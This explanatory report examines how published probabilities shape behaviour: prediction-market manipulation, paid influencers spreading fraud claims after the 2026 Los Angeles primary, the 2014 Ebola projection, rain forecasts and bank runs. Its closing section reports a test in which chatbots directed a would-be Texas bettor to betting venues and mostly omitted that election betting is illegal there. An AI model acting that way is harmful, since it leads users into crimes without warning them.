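A manipulator can also move the price by misleading traders. About two months before the midterms, a made-up company called Median Strategies released fake polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and on elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the numbers as real, and the mayor, Karen Bass, shared the Los Angeles poll, whose results were good for her.

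Many people assumed that someone was trying to rig the odds. Unlike Trader B's scheme, this would have been a way to make money directly instead of losing it. A trader could buy at 40 cents, publish a fake poll and sell at 45 cents.

There is no evidence that this happened. The 21-year-old behind the polls called them "a short-term social experiment" and denied placing any bets on those races. Michigan Public's sources said that Kalshi had found no such bets on his account, and that he didn't appear to have an account on Polymarket. These checks can't rule out that a friend placed a bet or that he bet anonymously on Polymarket's offshore platform.

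Kalshi says its markets "barely reacted" to the fake polls and calls election markets a filter for misinformation. If the markets did barely react, its traders were more careful than some journalists. But even a real poll from an unknown firm should barely move a sensible price, so this was an easy test of Kalshi's claim. The immediate suspicion of a betting scheme also matters, because Choo and colleagues found that suspicion alone can make people ignore useful prices.

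Candidates have a more obvious reason to move the odds. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians have often bet on themselves to look more likely to win. In *Coming to an election near you*, Motta and Ralston (2026) report that in 2026 candidates from both parties faced criticism for betting on their own campaigns, and Kalshi fined a former candidate for governor. They argue that such bets can make a campaign look stronger than it is and bring it better coverage, which could persuade voters that the candidate can win. This is plausible for a little-known candidate in a thin market, where $100 may be enough to move the price, but Motta and Ralston give no example in which it worked.

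Some campaign staff admitted to NPR that they had bought contracts on their own candidate before the campaign released a favourable poll. This is insider trading, which means trading on information the public doesn't have. It may be unfair to whoever took the other side of the bet, but it moves the price towards what the poll will show. A candidate who buys contracts only to look popular moves the price away from the evidence. Kalshi bans political staff from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens who tried.

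### Bets that reward changing the event

Some traders can make their own forecast come true. The clearest confirmed case is former congressman George Santos, whom Michigan Public lists among the traders that prediction markets caught in 2026. He bet that he would not attend the president's State of the Union address, so he could win by staying away. If the contracts cost 20 cents each, a $2,000 bet would pay $10,000.

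Santos had inside knowledge and could also decide the outcome. Michigan Public describes the case as insider trading, but *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) treats the two problems separately, using the term "corruption-prone event contracts" for bets whose result a trader can substantially influence, personally or through someone else.

In two federal cases from 2026, the defendants are accused of using secret information to bet, not of changing the event to win a bet. Prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with placing bets based on classified information about a covert operation. They also charged a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by trading on the company's unpublished rankings of popular searches.

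Bettors may also pressure people who report what happened. Motta and Ralston mention death threats from gamblers to a journalist covering an Iranian missile attack on Israel. If an exchange uses press reports to decide who has won, a bettor can profit as much from changing a report as from changing the event.

Macey and Enriques would allow most informed trading, because it usually makes the forecast more accurate, and rely on existing laws to punish people who betray a confidence. But they want exchanges and regulators to refuse to list contracts whose outcomes traders can control. They compare this with insurance law, which lets people insure a life only if the death would cause them a loss. A policy on a stranger's life would give the holder a reason to want the stranger dead, so the law doesn't recognise it.

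An accurate market can still be corrupted in this way. If someone bets on an event and then causes it, the price will have been right, so a market full of such bets could pass every calibration test.

A bettor would find it very hard to change the result of an election, but many of the newer midterm markets were about smaller matters. ACDC found that the share of congressional markets on who would win a race fell from 92% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. The others included markets on turnout, winning margins, endorsements and whether someone would announce a candidacy. A single politician can decide whether to endorse a colleague or run for office. There is little money to win by changing that decision when the market is thin, but the temptation grows as more people bet, even though the extra money makes the price harder to manipulate by trading alone.

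## When the favourite loses: Los Angeles and Wisconsin in 2026

Even unmanipulated odds can damage trust in an election. When a strong favourite loses, some supporters will doubt the count rather than the forecast. This happened in Los Angeles in June 2026, and prediction market companies were paying some of the people who spread the doubts.

### The Los Angeles count

Los Angeles held a nonpartisan mayoral primary on June 2, with the top two candidates advancing to a November run-off. The mayor, Karen Bass, faced Nithya Raman, a progressive Democrat on the city council, and Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality-television star. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the run-off. Kalshi’s estimate was 79% at one point before the vote.

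The polls were less encouraging for Pratt. The final survey by the University of California, Berkeley, and the Los Angeles Times had Bass at 26%, Raman at 25% and Pratt at 22% (DiResta, *Red Mirage, Blue Shift, Online Cope*, 2026). Pratt had risen from 14% in March, and traders may have expected him to keep rising. But even if the poll had been too inaccurate to rank the three, each would have had only a two-in-three chance of finishing in the top two. To justify 75%, traders needed some other reason to think Pratt was stronger than his rivals.

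Traders may have taken his popularity online as a sign that he would win, although many of his viewers lived elsewhere and couldn't vote. The million-dollar bet on him is a less likely explanation for his high odds, if Kalshi is right that it affected them only very briefly.

At first the traders seemed to have been right. Pratt led Raman by about 40,300 votes on election night, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *LA mayoral primary* (2026). His lead fell to 20,700 by Friday evening and 7,500 by Saturday evening. Raman passed him on Sunday, and on Monday, June 8, she led by 21,800 votes with 93% of the votes counted, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *LA mayor's race* (2026). In the final count, Raman had 29.0% and Pratt 25.5%, a gap of 3.5 points, close to the 3-point gap in the final poll.

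The shift happened because Los Angeles counts postal ballots in roughly the order they arrive, and many Democrats had returned theirs in the last few days, according to The Journal's *Progressive Nithya Raman advances to November runoff*. Between election night and June 8, Raman gained about 119,000 votes and Pratt about 57,000. The count had shifted in a similar way in the 2022 mayoral election, when the property developer Rick Caruso led Bass by about 12,000 votes early on but lost by about nine points.

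### Falling odds as evidence of fraud

Traders turned against Pratt before Raman overtook him in the count. By Friday, one influencer was calling the contest "a dead heat on Kalshi", although Pratt was still more than 20,000 votes ahead. The traders were allowing for the ballots still to come, but anyone who took the early count for the real result could easily think they had inside knowledge. DiResta found people arguing that the market had moved against Pratt because traders knew the race was rigged.

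A steady fall in Pratt's odds is better evidence that traders had made a mistake. If on election night they had fully allowed for the usual shift in later ballots, his price should have fallen only when those ballots favoured Raman by more than they expected. If the fall was predictable, traders could have made money by betting against Pratt straight away.

The day after the vote, the influencer Mila Joy shared a Polymarket graph of Pratt's falling odds with half a million followers and claimed that officials would keep counting until he lost. David Freeman, who posts as Gunther Eagleman, shared Kalshi's odds and asked whether California was cheating. Both posts carried a small "paid partnership" label, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026). Semafor reported that another influencer, Matt Van Swol, posted Kalshi's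 odds and claimed that nearly 100% of late votes were going to anyone but Pratt. This was false, as Pratt received 57,000 of the later votes.

People not known to be paid by either company made similar claims. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, quoted a post about Pratt's declining odds and asked whether officials were counting until they got the result they wanted. President Trump called the race "rigged", without evidence. On Kalshi's site, a user who had bet on Pratt wrote "Same old California fraud", according to the Miami Herald's *People are betting on elections in prediction markets. Congress is watching*. Pratt had not alleged fraud by that Saturday.

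Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told NPR that people often confuse the odds of winning with vote share. Someone who thought traders expected Pratt to get 75% of the vote would have found a result of 25.5% very hard to believe.

It is unclear how much the odds added to the suspicion. Trump had long tried to link postal voting with fraud, and California's slow count would probably have attracted fraud claims anyway. Stephen Richer, a Republican who dealt with fraud allegations as a county recorder in Arizona after the 2020 election, recalled people pointing to graphs showing sudden jumps in Joe Biden's vote total. He thought they were now using market graphs to make a similar argument. In 2026, though, companies were also paying influencers to circulate the graphs.

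### Rules for paid influencers

Former employees told NPR that Kalshi and Polymarket had each recruited large numbers of influencers to share their odds, offering as much as $500 a post. The companies were paying for publicity, not for fraud claims, but Emerson Brooking, who studies disinformation at the Atlantic Council, argued that the arrangement gave influencers a reason to make such claims. An influencer who blames fraud when the odds turn out wrong can keep both the audience and the contract, but blaming the market puts the contract at risk.

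Until then, Kalshi had mostly let its paid partners write what they liked. On June 5, after reporters asked about the posts, it told several influencers to delete them, saying the posts broke its marketing policies. By the following Monday, it had confirmed a ban on partners questioning an election's integrity.

Polymarket said it was withdrawing its sponsorship of some creators, but it didn't ask anyone to delete a post. The "paid partnership" label disappeared from posts by two of the creators. This distanced the company from the claims, which stayed online, and new readers could no longer see that the posts had started out as paid promotions.

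In an October memo to partners, quoted in The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026), Kalshi barred them from questioning the accuracy of an official vote tally or a legal ruling on the election. Kalshi said it would end its contract with anyone who claimed without evidence that a result was "corrupted, rigged, compromised, or otherwise improperly administered".

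These rules would have covered the worst of the June posts, but they don't apply to politicians, ordinary bettors or unpaid influencers. A paid partner could also post a graph of collapsing odds without comment and let followers make the accusation.

### Wisconsin and the 5% chance

The odds were further off in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August. Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning, but she lost to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point. Polls had also pointed to an easy win for Hong, and traders seem to have trusted them too much, although in Los Angeles traders would have done better to trust the final poll.

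Polymarket deleted a post on X that had given Hong a 96% chance of winning. If a company removes its failed forecasts and leaves the successful ones, people who follow its account will think its forecasts are more accurate than they are.

Kalshi's founders defended the forecast. Tarek Mansour said that a 95% forecast had left the underdog about a one-in-20 chance, and Luana Lopes Lara wrote, "5% is not 0%". They were right that one upset can't refute the forecast, but the upset is still evidence against it. A forecaster who had given Hong a 70% chance of winning would have rated her defeat six times as likely as Kalshi's traders did.

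The narrow margin doesn't make the forecast look much better. If the lead follows a bell curve, a 95% chance of winning means that the expected lead is about 1.64 times its standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 8 points, which is plausible for a primary, Hong's expected lead was about 13 points, so a near-tie was a miss of about 13 points.

Kalshi's founders could give the same answer after any upset, so testing their claim takes a long record of forecasts. If a well-calibrated market gives 20 favourites a 95% chance each, one should lose on average, but there is a 7.5% chance that three or more will, so three upsets would be only weak evidence that the market is miscalibrated. With 200 independent forecasts, the expected number of upsets is 10, and the chance of 16 or more is below 5%. If such favourites really lost 10% of the time, that chance would be about 86%, so a record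 of this length would usually reveal the error.

Any assessment of the markets' accuracy has to include their successes. In May, Kalshi's traders gave Representative Thomas Massie about a 75% chance of winning his Republican primary in Kentucky, and he lost. If the Massie, Pratt and Hong races were independent, the chance of all three favourites losing was about 1 in 320, based on the market odds. But people remember these races because the favourites lost, so the calculation is almost no evidence about the hundreds of other markets that year. The same is true of the surprises in Brazil and Serbia that the Wall Street Journal added to the list, quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

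Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied 2,500 markets and found that Polymarket got 67% of them right, making it less accurate than Kalshi or PredictIt, according to DL News. Good calibration would produce exactly that rate if the favourites had an average price of 67 cents.

Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, a running record of 6,810 election markets, gives Kalshi and Polymarket a combined Brier score of 0.08 the day before the vote. Someone who gave every event a 50% chance would score 0.25, so the prices were informative, but the score also depends on how many races were easy to call. To check Kalshi's defence directly, an analyst would have to count how often the favourite lost across all forecasts near 95%.

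### How suspicious an upset should make people

An upset can be a reason to suspect fraud, but how strong a reason depends on what a person believed beforehand. Let f be the chance a voter gives, before the election, to someone stealing it from the favourite, and u the chance that the favourite loses honestly. If any attempt at fraud would succeed, then after the favourite loses

chance of fraud = f / (f + (1 − f) × u)

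| Voter's belief in fraud before the election | After a 75% favourite loses | After a 95% favourite loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 69% |

A voter who trusts the system has little reason to stop trusting it even after a 95% favourite loses, but one who was already suspicious may become fairly sure of fraud. This may help explain why the Los Angeles result caused a bigger scandal than Wisconsin's, even though it was less surprising. After Wisconsin, Grigera Naón reported criticism of the markets' accuracy and reputation. In Los Angeles, many of Pratt's supporters had heard for years that postal votes were suspect, and they watched those votes erase his lead.

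The table's figures also depend on taking the odds at face value. If the final poll had persuaded a voter that Pratt's chance of missing the run-off without fraud was 50% instead of 25%, an initial 10% suspicion of fraud would rise to 18%, not 31%. Overconfident odds therefore make honest results look more suspicious than they should.

A survey by the Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions (PLEJ), a nonprofit network of election officials, found that more than a third of likely voters would have less confidence in an election if the outcome differed from market odds. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026) reports this finding but does not give the number of people surveyed or the exact question.

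The wording could make a large difference, because mentioning market odds as a possible reason for doubt may lead people to a doubt they would not otherwise have had. Respondents may have imagined either a 55% or a 95% favourite losing, and either their own candidate or the opponent winning. Many probably knew little about the subject, as Navigator Research's April survey suggests.

People's answers about how they would feel also don't reliably predict what they would do. Someone who reports less confidence might still accept the result and vote next time. Supporters of a losing candidate often trust elections less even without seeing a forecast, so a better test would compare those who had seen the odds with similar supporters who hadn't. The 2022 experiment by Yang and colleagues came closest, but it measured how a wrong forecast affected trust in the forecast rather than in the election.

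Election officials still have reason to worry about a small minority. Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, said he and other officials had to respond to a "whole new layer of misinformation and speculation" after the primary. Jim Allen, an elections director in Pennsylvania, expects some people who lose a lot of money to suspect the count, and other experts fear threats against election workers. The Miami Herald reported that Koleman Strumpf, an economist who studies prediction markets, sees no evidence that these markets have ever changed an election result. Officials could face harassment even if he is right.

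Betting can also affect who is allowed to vote. In Wisconsin, it is a felony to vote in an election after betting on its outcome. When officials warned voters about this, Kalshi accused them of "active voter suppression", a description that the election-law scholar Rick Hasen rejected.

### The November midterms

Traders correctly expected the Democrats to do well in the midterms, and the party won the House and the Senate. Kalshi's traders had put the chance of a "blue tsunami" at 55% as early as April, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, told Reuters that the markets had pointed to Democratic wins throughout the closing weeks. A national swing to one party helps it in both chambers, so the two correct forecasts don't count as two separate successes.

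The most prominent miss was in South Carolina. On the afternoon of the election, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Republican Darline Graham a 70% chance of winning the Senate race, but Democrat Annie Andrews won. She was the first Democrat to win a Senate seat there in 28 years, according to Reuters' *Democrat Andrews’ South Carolina midterm victory defies prediction markets odds* (2026). Traders had given her a 30% chance in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier, so someone relying on that result alone would have been far more surprised than someone following the markets.

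A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. If this means that the favourite won 98% of the time, it is less impressive than it sounds, because most seats in Congress are safe. If, for example, the winner was obvious in 400 of the 470 seats at stake, a forecaster who named the wrong winner in 10 of the other 70 would still be right in 98% of all races.

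Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, concentrated on harder cases and found that markets largely did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. This method penalises polls heavily for small errors. A poll that shows a candidate leading by one point counts as a complete miss if the candidate loses by one point, although the poll's margin was only two points out. A handful of selected races also can't show how often the markets' favourites won.

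The New York Times used statistical methods to compare market odds with poll-based forecasts over the whole campaign. The markets were more accurate only near Election Day, when polls and forecasts were becoming out of date, according to the passage quoted by Political Wire. Traders can respond to news until the last minute, while a forecaster may have no new polls to use. Some of the markets' late advantage may therefore have come from newer information rather than better judgement. Television audiences had been watching the odds for weeks before the markets gained that advantage.

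In Los Angeles, the market's accuracy can depend heavily on which day's price is scored. On June 16, Kalshi's price gave Bass a 63% chance of winning in November, but Raman beat her by almost 10 points. The June price would count as a miss, but the final price might not, because traders had more than four months to change their minds.

It is not yet clear how common fraud claims based on market odds were after the midterms. During the campaign, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, which studies election rumours, began tracking how people misrepresent prediction markets. A week before the vote, Rachel Moran, a researcher there, told the news agency AFP that this was becoming a significant part of the center's work and that money gave people more reason to create rumours. The center also published guides to election forecasts and to "rigged election" rumours, and On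 the Media's *Place Your Bets!* recommended these guides to listeners.

The midterms may have given people less material for such claims than Los Angeles did, because most of the closely watched results matched traders' expectations. In South Carolina a Republican favourite did lose, and Trump had made unsubstantiated fraud allegations before the vote. But Reuters was reporting Andrews's victory by the early hours of Wednesday, so there was no week of falling odds to share.

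## Warnings about epidemics, storms and bank failures

Election forecasters usually hope their numbers won't change the result, but health officials and weather services publish warnings because they want people to act. If people respond to an epidemic forecast by avoiding infection, the epidemic slows and the forecast turns out too high. Preparing for a storm doesn't change the storm, but depositors who withdraw their money because a bank may fail make it more likely to fail.

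A forecaster's past accuracy is a straightforward test only for the weather, because warnings can change the course of an epidemic or a bank's fate. An epidemic warning can look like a false alarm if people acted on it and limited the spread. A forecast that a sound bank will fail will look correct if it helped bring the bank down.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by January 20, 2015. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues extended the growth seen up to late August, which gave about 550,000 reported cases, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for unreported cases. They derived that factor by comparing their model's prediction of hospital beds in use with experts' estimates.

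Both figures assumed that governments would add no further measures and that families would not change how they nursed the sick or buried the dead. The paper also projected that the epidemic would be almost over by January 20 if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places with a lower risk of transmission by late December. In another scenario, each 30-day delay in expanding treatment roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak. The CDC had in effect published a conditional forecast, in which 1.4 million was the figure for no further action.

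By the end of the epidemic in 2016, the World Health Organization had counted about 28,600 cases in West Africa, nearly 25,000 of them in Liberia and Sierra Leone. These are reported cases, so they should be compared with the projection of 550,000 reported cases, which is 22 times the count for those two countries.

Much of the response was already under way when the warning was published, so the warning may not have been what prevented the rest. Meltzer and colleagues noted that the US government and international organisations had recently announced commitments, and that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as those measures took effect. By January, aid workers had built treatment units, handed out home-care kits and run education programmes, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015). The projection may have sped up this work, but it can't have caused commitments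 that came before it, unless officials had seen the figures early.

Long projections of exponential growth are also very sensitive to small errors. To get from 21,000 cases at the end of September, corrected for under-reporting, to 1.4 million on January 20, the total had to double about six times in 16 weeks, or roughly every 18 days. If it had doubled every 30 days, it would have reached only about 280,000. People near an outbreak may also change their habits because neighbours are dying, whether or not the CDC publishes a projection. Meltzer and colleagues listed such spontaneous changes as a limitation of their model, and suggested that projections of about three months might be more appropriate.

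The effect of the CDC's warning is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the CDC had not published it. The gap between the projection and the outcome doesn't measure this effect, because the CDC could have widened the gap just by raising its projection. Estimating the effect would take evidence such as dated records of governments increasing their aid because of the projection, or a comparison of similar districts that did and didn't hear about it.

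### Panic and shortages

Officials sometimes hesitate to publish alarming figures because they fear panic. Several of the 21 forecasting experts interviewed for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues, 2025) also mentioned panic when asked about the harm forecasts can do. These are opinions about what might happen, and the study did not measure how the public reacted to any forecast.

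Disaster researchers use the word "panic" more narrowly than most people do. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who began studying panic in the 1950s, defined it as acute fear and a loss of self-control, followed by flight without regard for others. Walking quickly out of a burning building or buying extra food before a storm is not panic by this definition. Quarantelli and later researchers found that panic is rare, because people in danger usually stay with their families, help strangers and keep following ordinary social rules. It is most likely when people believe they are about to be trapped and that nobody can help them.

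More often, people do too little. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites reports that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". About two-thirds of residents in some of the most exposed parts of New York stayed at home when Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012.

Shortages can happen without any panic. The economists Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied records of British households' shopping in early 2020. Demand for food staples and household supplies rose sharply in the days before the first Covid-19 lockdown, mainly because more households than usual bought these goods. The average amount bought on each trip rose only slightly.

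Suppose one household in ten normally buys toilet paper on a given day. If two in ten do, sales double even though each buys only the usual amount, and a shop with a week's supply runs out in half a week. Other shoppers who see the empty shelf then have a sensible reason to buy early. The households in the study were responding to news of the virus and the coming restrictions, so the study doesn't show how people would have responded to a published probability. But it suggests that a warning could empty shops even if everyone reacted moderately.

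### What a 30% chance of rain means

Americans have seen rain probabilities in weather forecasts since 1965, which makes them one of the oldest forms of probability shown to a mass audience. In Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues' *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), researchers asked 750 people in public places in five cities what such a forecast meant. They offered three answers:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
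- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain, they mean that it rains on 30% of days like the one forecast. About two-thirds of people asked in New York chose this meaning, but only between a fifth and a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was "30% of the time". Some people gave their own explanations, for example that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. The New York result may overstate how well Americans understand these forecasts. The psychologist Susan Joslyn, who with colleagues questioned 450 college students, told the journalist Begley that only about half the population understands a 20% chance of rain.

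The disagreement matters because rain is certain if the forecast refers to time or area, while on the correct reading it may not rain at all. Yet the three groups gave similar answers when Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to area.

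People may have learned from experience what sort of day follows a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, even if they can't explain the number. Voters have far less opportunity to learn from experience, because they see only a few major elections in a decade. Mistaking a win probability for a vote share is also a bigger error than the misreadings of rain forecasts.

Forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by saying what the percentage refers to, as in "it rains on three out of ten days like this". Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough for people to understand rain probabilities. Those who had lived with them for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to understand them, and people in Amsterdam, where they had appeared since 1975, did no better than people in the other European cities.

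### Probabilities and decisions about ice

People can make better decisions with a probability even if they don't use it perfectly. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) tested this with a game about icy roads.

In the first experiment, 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 simulated winter days. Each day they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They could win a small amount of real money by managing their budget well. To keep costs as low as possible in the long run, a player should salt whenever

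probability of freezing × $6,000 > $1,000

which means whenever the probability is above 16.7%. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Some players also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or a frequency, and others saw advice on whether to salt, based on the 16.7% rule.

| Forecast | Average daily loss compared with the best decisions | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
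| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and "20% chance" | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 |

The losses are based on the probability of freezing each night, so lucky guesses don't reduce them. Both versions of the probability led to significantly better decisions and more trust than the temperature alone. The difference between the percentage and frequency versions could be due to chance.

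Probabilities also helped when the forecasts became less accurate. Halfway through the game, the typical error in the temperature forecast doubled. The average daily loss rose from $140 to $521 for players who saw only the temperature, and from $91 to $355 for those who also saw a probability. LeClerc suggests that an incorrect forecast seems less wrong if the forecaster has already admitted it might be wrong.

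All these results come from players who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among players who saw the less accurate ones first, showing a probability had no significant effect on decisions or trust. These players also trusted the more accurate forecasts less than the players who saw them first did. A good display may therefore help only forecasters who already have a good record.

The probabilities were least helpful when the risk was small but still high enough to justify salting. On days with a 17% to 23% chance of freezing, players who saw a percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Players who hadn't worked out the 16.7% rule may have thought a 20% chance was safe.

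Showing a low probability in an emergency warning can be a serious problem, because precautions against a disaster can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely. If evacuating costs a family $500 and staying could cost them $100,000, they should leave at any risk above 0.5%, even without counting the danger to their lives. But a forecast of a 5% chance might persuade them to stay.

Advice alone did little in the first experiment, and explaining the reasoning behind it did not significantly improve costs or trust in the second. In a third experiment, with 178 students, Joslyn and LeClerc combined advice with a probability. The average daily cost fell from $1,121 with the temperature alone to $1,034 with advice and a percentage. LeClerc recommends this combination, but players who saw it still failed to salt on 60% of the days when the risk was just high enough to justify salting.

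### Why depositors withdraw together

A depositor may do best to withdraw money from a sound bank if other depositors are about to do the same. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983. Banks promise to repay depositors at any time but lend most of the money for years, and they can sell those loans quickly only at a loss.

Suppose 100 people each deposit $100. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out $8,000, which will bring in $8,500 next year. If nobody withdraws early, each depositor gets $105. The bank's cash covers the first 20 people who withdraw early, but after that it has to sell loans for half of what it lent.

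| People who withdraw today | Each of them gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 | $106 |
| 25 | $100 | $99 |
| 40 | $100 | $71 |
| 60 | $100 | Nothing |

If only 20 people withdraw, those who wait get slightly more than $105, because the 20 have given up their share of the interest. Once 25 people withdraw, those who wait would have done better to withdraw too. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank can pay only 60 of them, so each gets $60 on average, which is still better than waiting and getting nothing. Everyone waiting and everyone withdrawing are therefore both stable outcomes, so the same bank can survive or fail depending on what its depositors do.

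A depositor who is unsure what the others will do has to weigh a small gain from waiting against a large loss. Let q be the chance that everyone else withdraws, and suppose that otherwise they all wait. The depositor should withdraw if

100(1 − q) + 60q > 105(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 7.7%. If every depositor sees and believes a forecast that puts the chance of a run at 10%, they will all withdraw and the bank will certainly fail. If the forecast is 5%, they will all wait. This jump in behaviour easily meets the condition for several fixed points, which a bandwagon effect could meet only if it were implausibly large.

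Deposit insurance removes the reason to join a bank run, because a depositor who is sure of getting the money back loses nothing by waiting, whatever others do. US insurance normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so companies with large balances have the most reason to watch one another.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Twitter

Silicon Valley Bank had real financial problems as well as nervous depositors. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it on March 10. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured.

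Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers were technology companies and investors who knew one another. *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) reports that tweets mentioning the bank's stock-market symbol increased sharply at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on March 9, roughly two and a half hours before tweets using its name. Representative Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, called the collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run". However, the timing alone can't show whether tweets caused withdrawals, because people also post about a run they can already see.

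Other banks provide better evidence. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) measured how much Twitter users had discussed each American regional bank before the run. Heavily discussed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run. Among banks that were already vulnerable to a run, more discussion was also associated with larger withdrawals. The run can't have caused discussion that came before it, but heavily discussed banks may still have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the estimate in a June 2023 draft was 6.6 points.

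Attention seems to have mattered more than what people said. Cookson and colleagues found that heavy attention made the usual risks of a run worse, particularly when many people retweeted the posts, while negative tweets did not. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in American banks between 2009 and 2022, before the Silicon Valley Bank run. When a bank's profits fell, so did its non-core deposits, which are mostly larger or less stable balances. The same fall in profits went with a 74% larger fall in these deposits at the third of banks that Twitter users discussed most than at the third they discussed least.

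The effect also appeared at banks whose finances were already easy to follow, which suggests that depositors were partly reacting to one another and not just getting news about profits faster through Twitter. It was stronger at banks with few assets they could sell quickly, as Diamond and Dybvig's theory predicts, and did not appear in core deposits, which include many insured accounts. Gam and colleagues also cite a study of a large Greek bank that attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to the bank's worsening finances and the rest to fear of what other depositors would do.

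### Public odds on a bank's failure

By October 2026, Polymarket was offering contracts on whether 19 of the world's biggest banks, including HSBC and Lloyds, would fail by the end of the year. A British member of Parliament urged regulators to act (Tupikova, 2026, *MP Urges Regulators to Act as Polymarket Takes Bets on HSBC*). Traders had put just over $77,000 into the contracts, according to Eastern Eye's *Polymarket Bets on HSBC and Lloyds Failure Put UK Regulators on Alert* (2026).

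A widely shown probability of a bank failing could affect depositors in a way that a private warning can't. Each large depositor would know that the others could see the same number, as Democrats did when they were deciding whether to press Biden to leave the race. Even a company treasurer who thinks the number is wrong may withdraw the company's money in case the others believe it.

The displayed probability may well be wrong. If traders had divided their $77,000 evenly, each bank's market would have held about $4,000. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that individual trades move prices unusually far in markets on financial events. Someone who had bet on a fall in a bank's shares could lose a few thousand dollars raising the displayed probability and make far more if frightened investors sold the shares.

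Tiny risks are also hard to price. Traders give up interest while they wait to be paid, so the screen could show a 4% chance of failure for a bank that is certain to survive the year. A 4-point error hardly matters in a close election, but it would be more than half of the 7.7% chance that starts a run in the example.

Showing the odds of a bank failure may have little effect, because most households' deposits are insured and large depositors can already follow a bank's share price and the cost of insuring its bonds against default. Both come from far bigger markets than Polymarket's. The odds would probably matter most if a broadcaster showed them while people were already worried, and if the bank was smaller and had many uninsured customers.

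The Twitter studies don't test this, because they measured how much people talked about a bank, not whether anyone had seen a probability that it would fail. For a better test, researchers could find cases where a single large bet, with no news behind it, raised a bank's displayed probability of failure. They could then compare uninsured deposits at that bank over the next few days with those at similar banks whose probabilities had not changed.

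## AI forecasts shown to millions of people

People can now get odds from a chatbot without visiting a betting site or watching the news. Someone who asks who will win an election may get a probability in the reply. The number may be a market price the chatbot found online or the AI model's own estimate based on polls, news and its training data. The reply doesn't always make clear which it is.

### Where people see the numbers

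According to *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), ChatGPT began displaying Kalshi's odds on World Cup matches in July 2026, in OpenAI's first deal with a prediction market. Kalshi and Polymarket also supply data to Google Finance and have announced partnerships to put their odds into results from Perplexity and Grok (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026, *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*).

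In October, Prem and Kshirsagar tested five free chatbots from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI. They posed as an Austin resident who wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the current odds and a place to bet. In 48 of 50 runs, the chatbot directed them to a betting venue, although their question named none. Betting on elections is a crime in Texas. Fewer than half of the replies about placing the bet mentioned the ban, although every chatbot mentioned it when asked about it directly. The chatbots might reply differently to a voter who only wants to know who is ahead.

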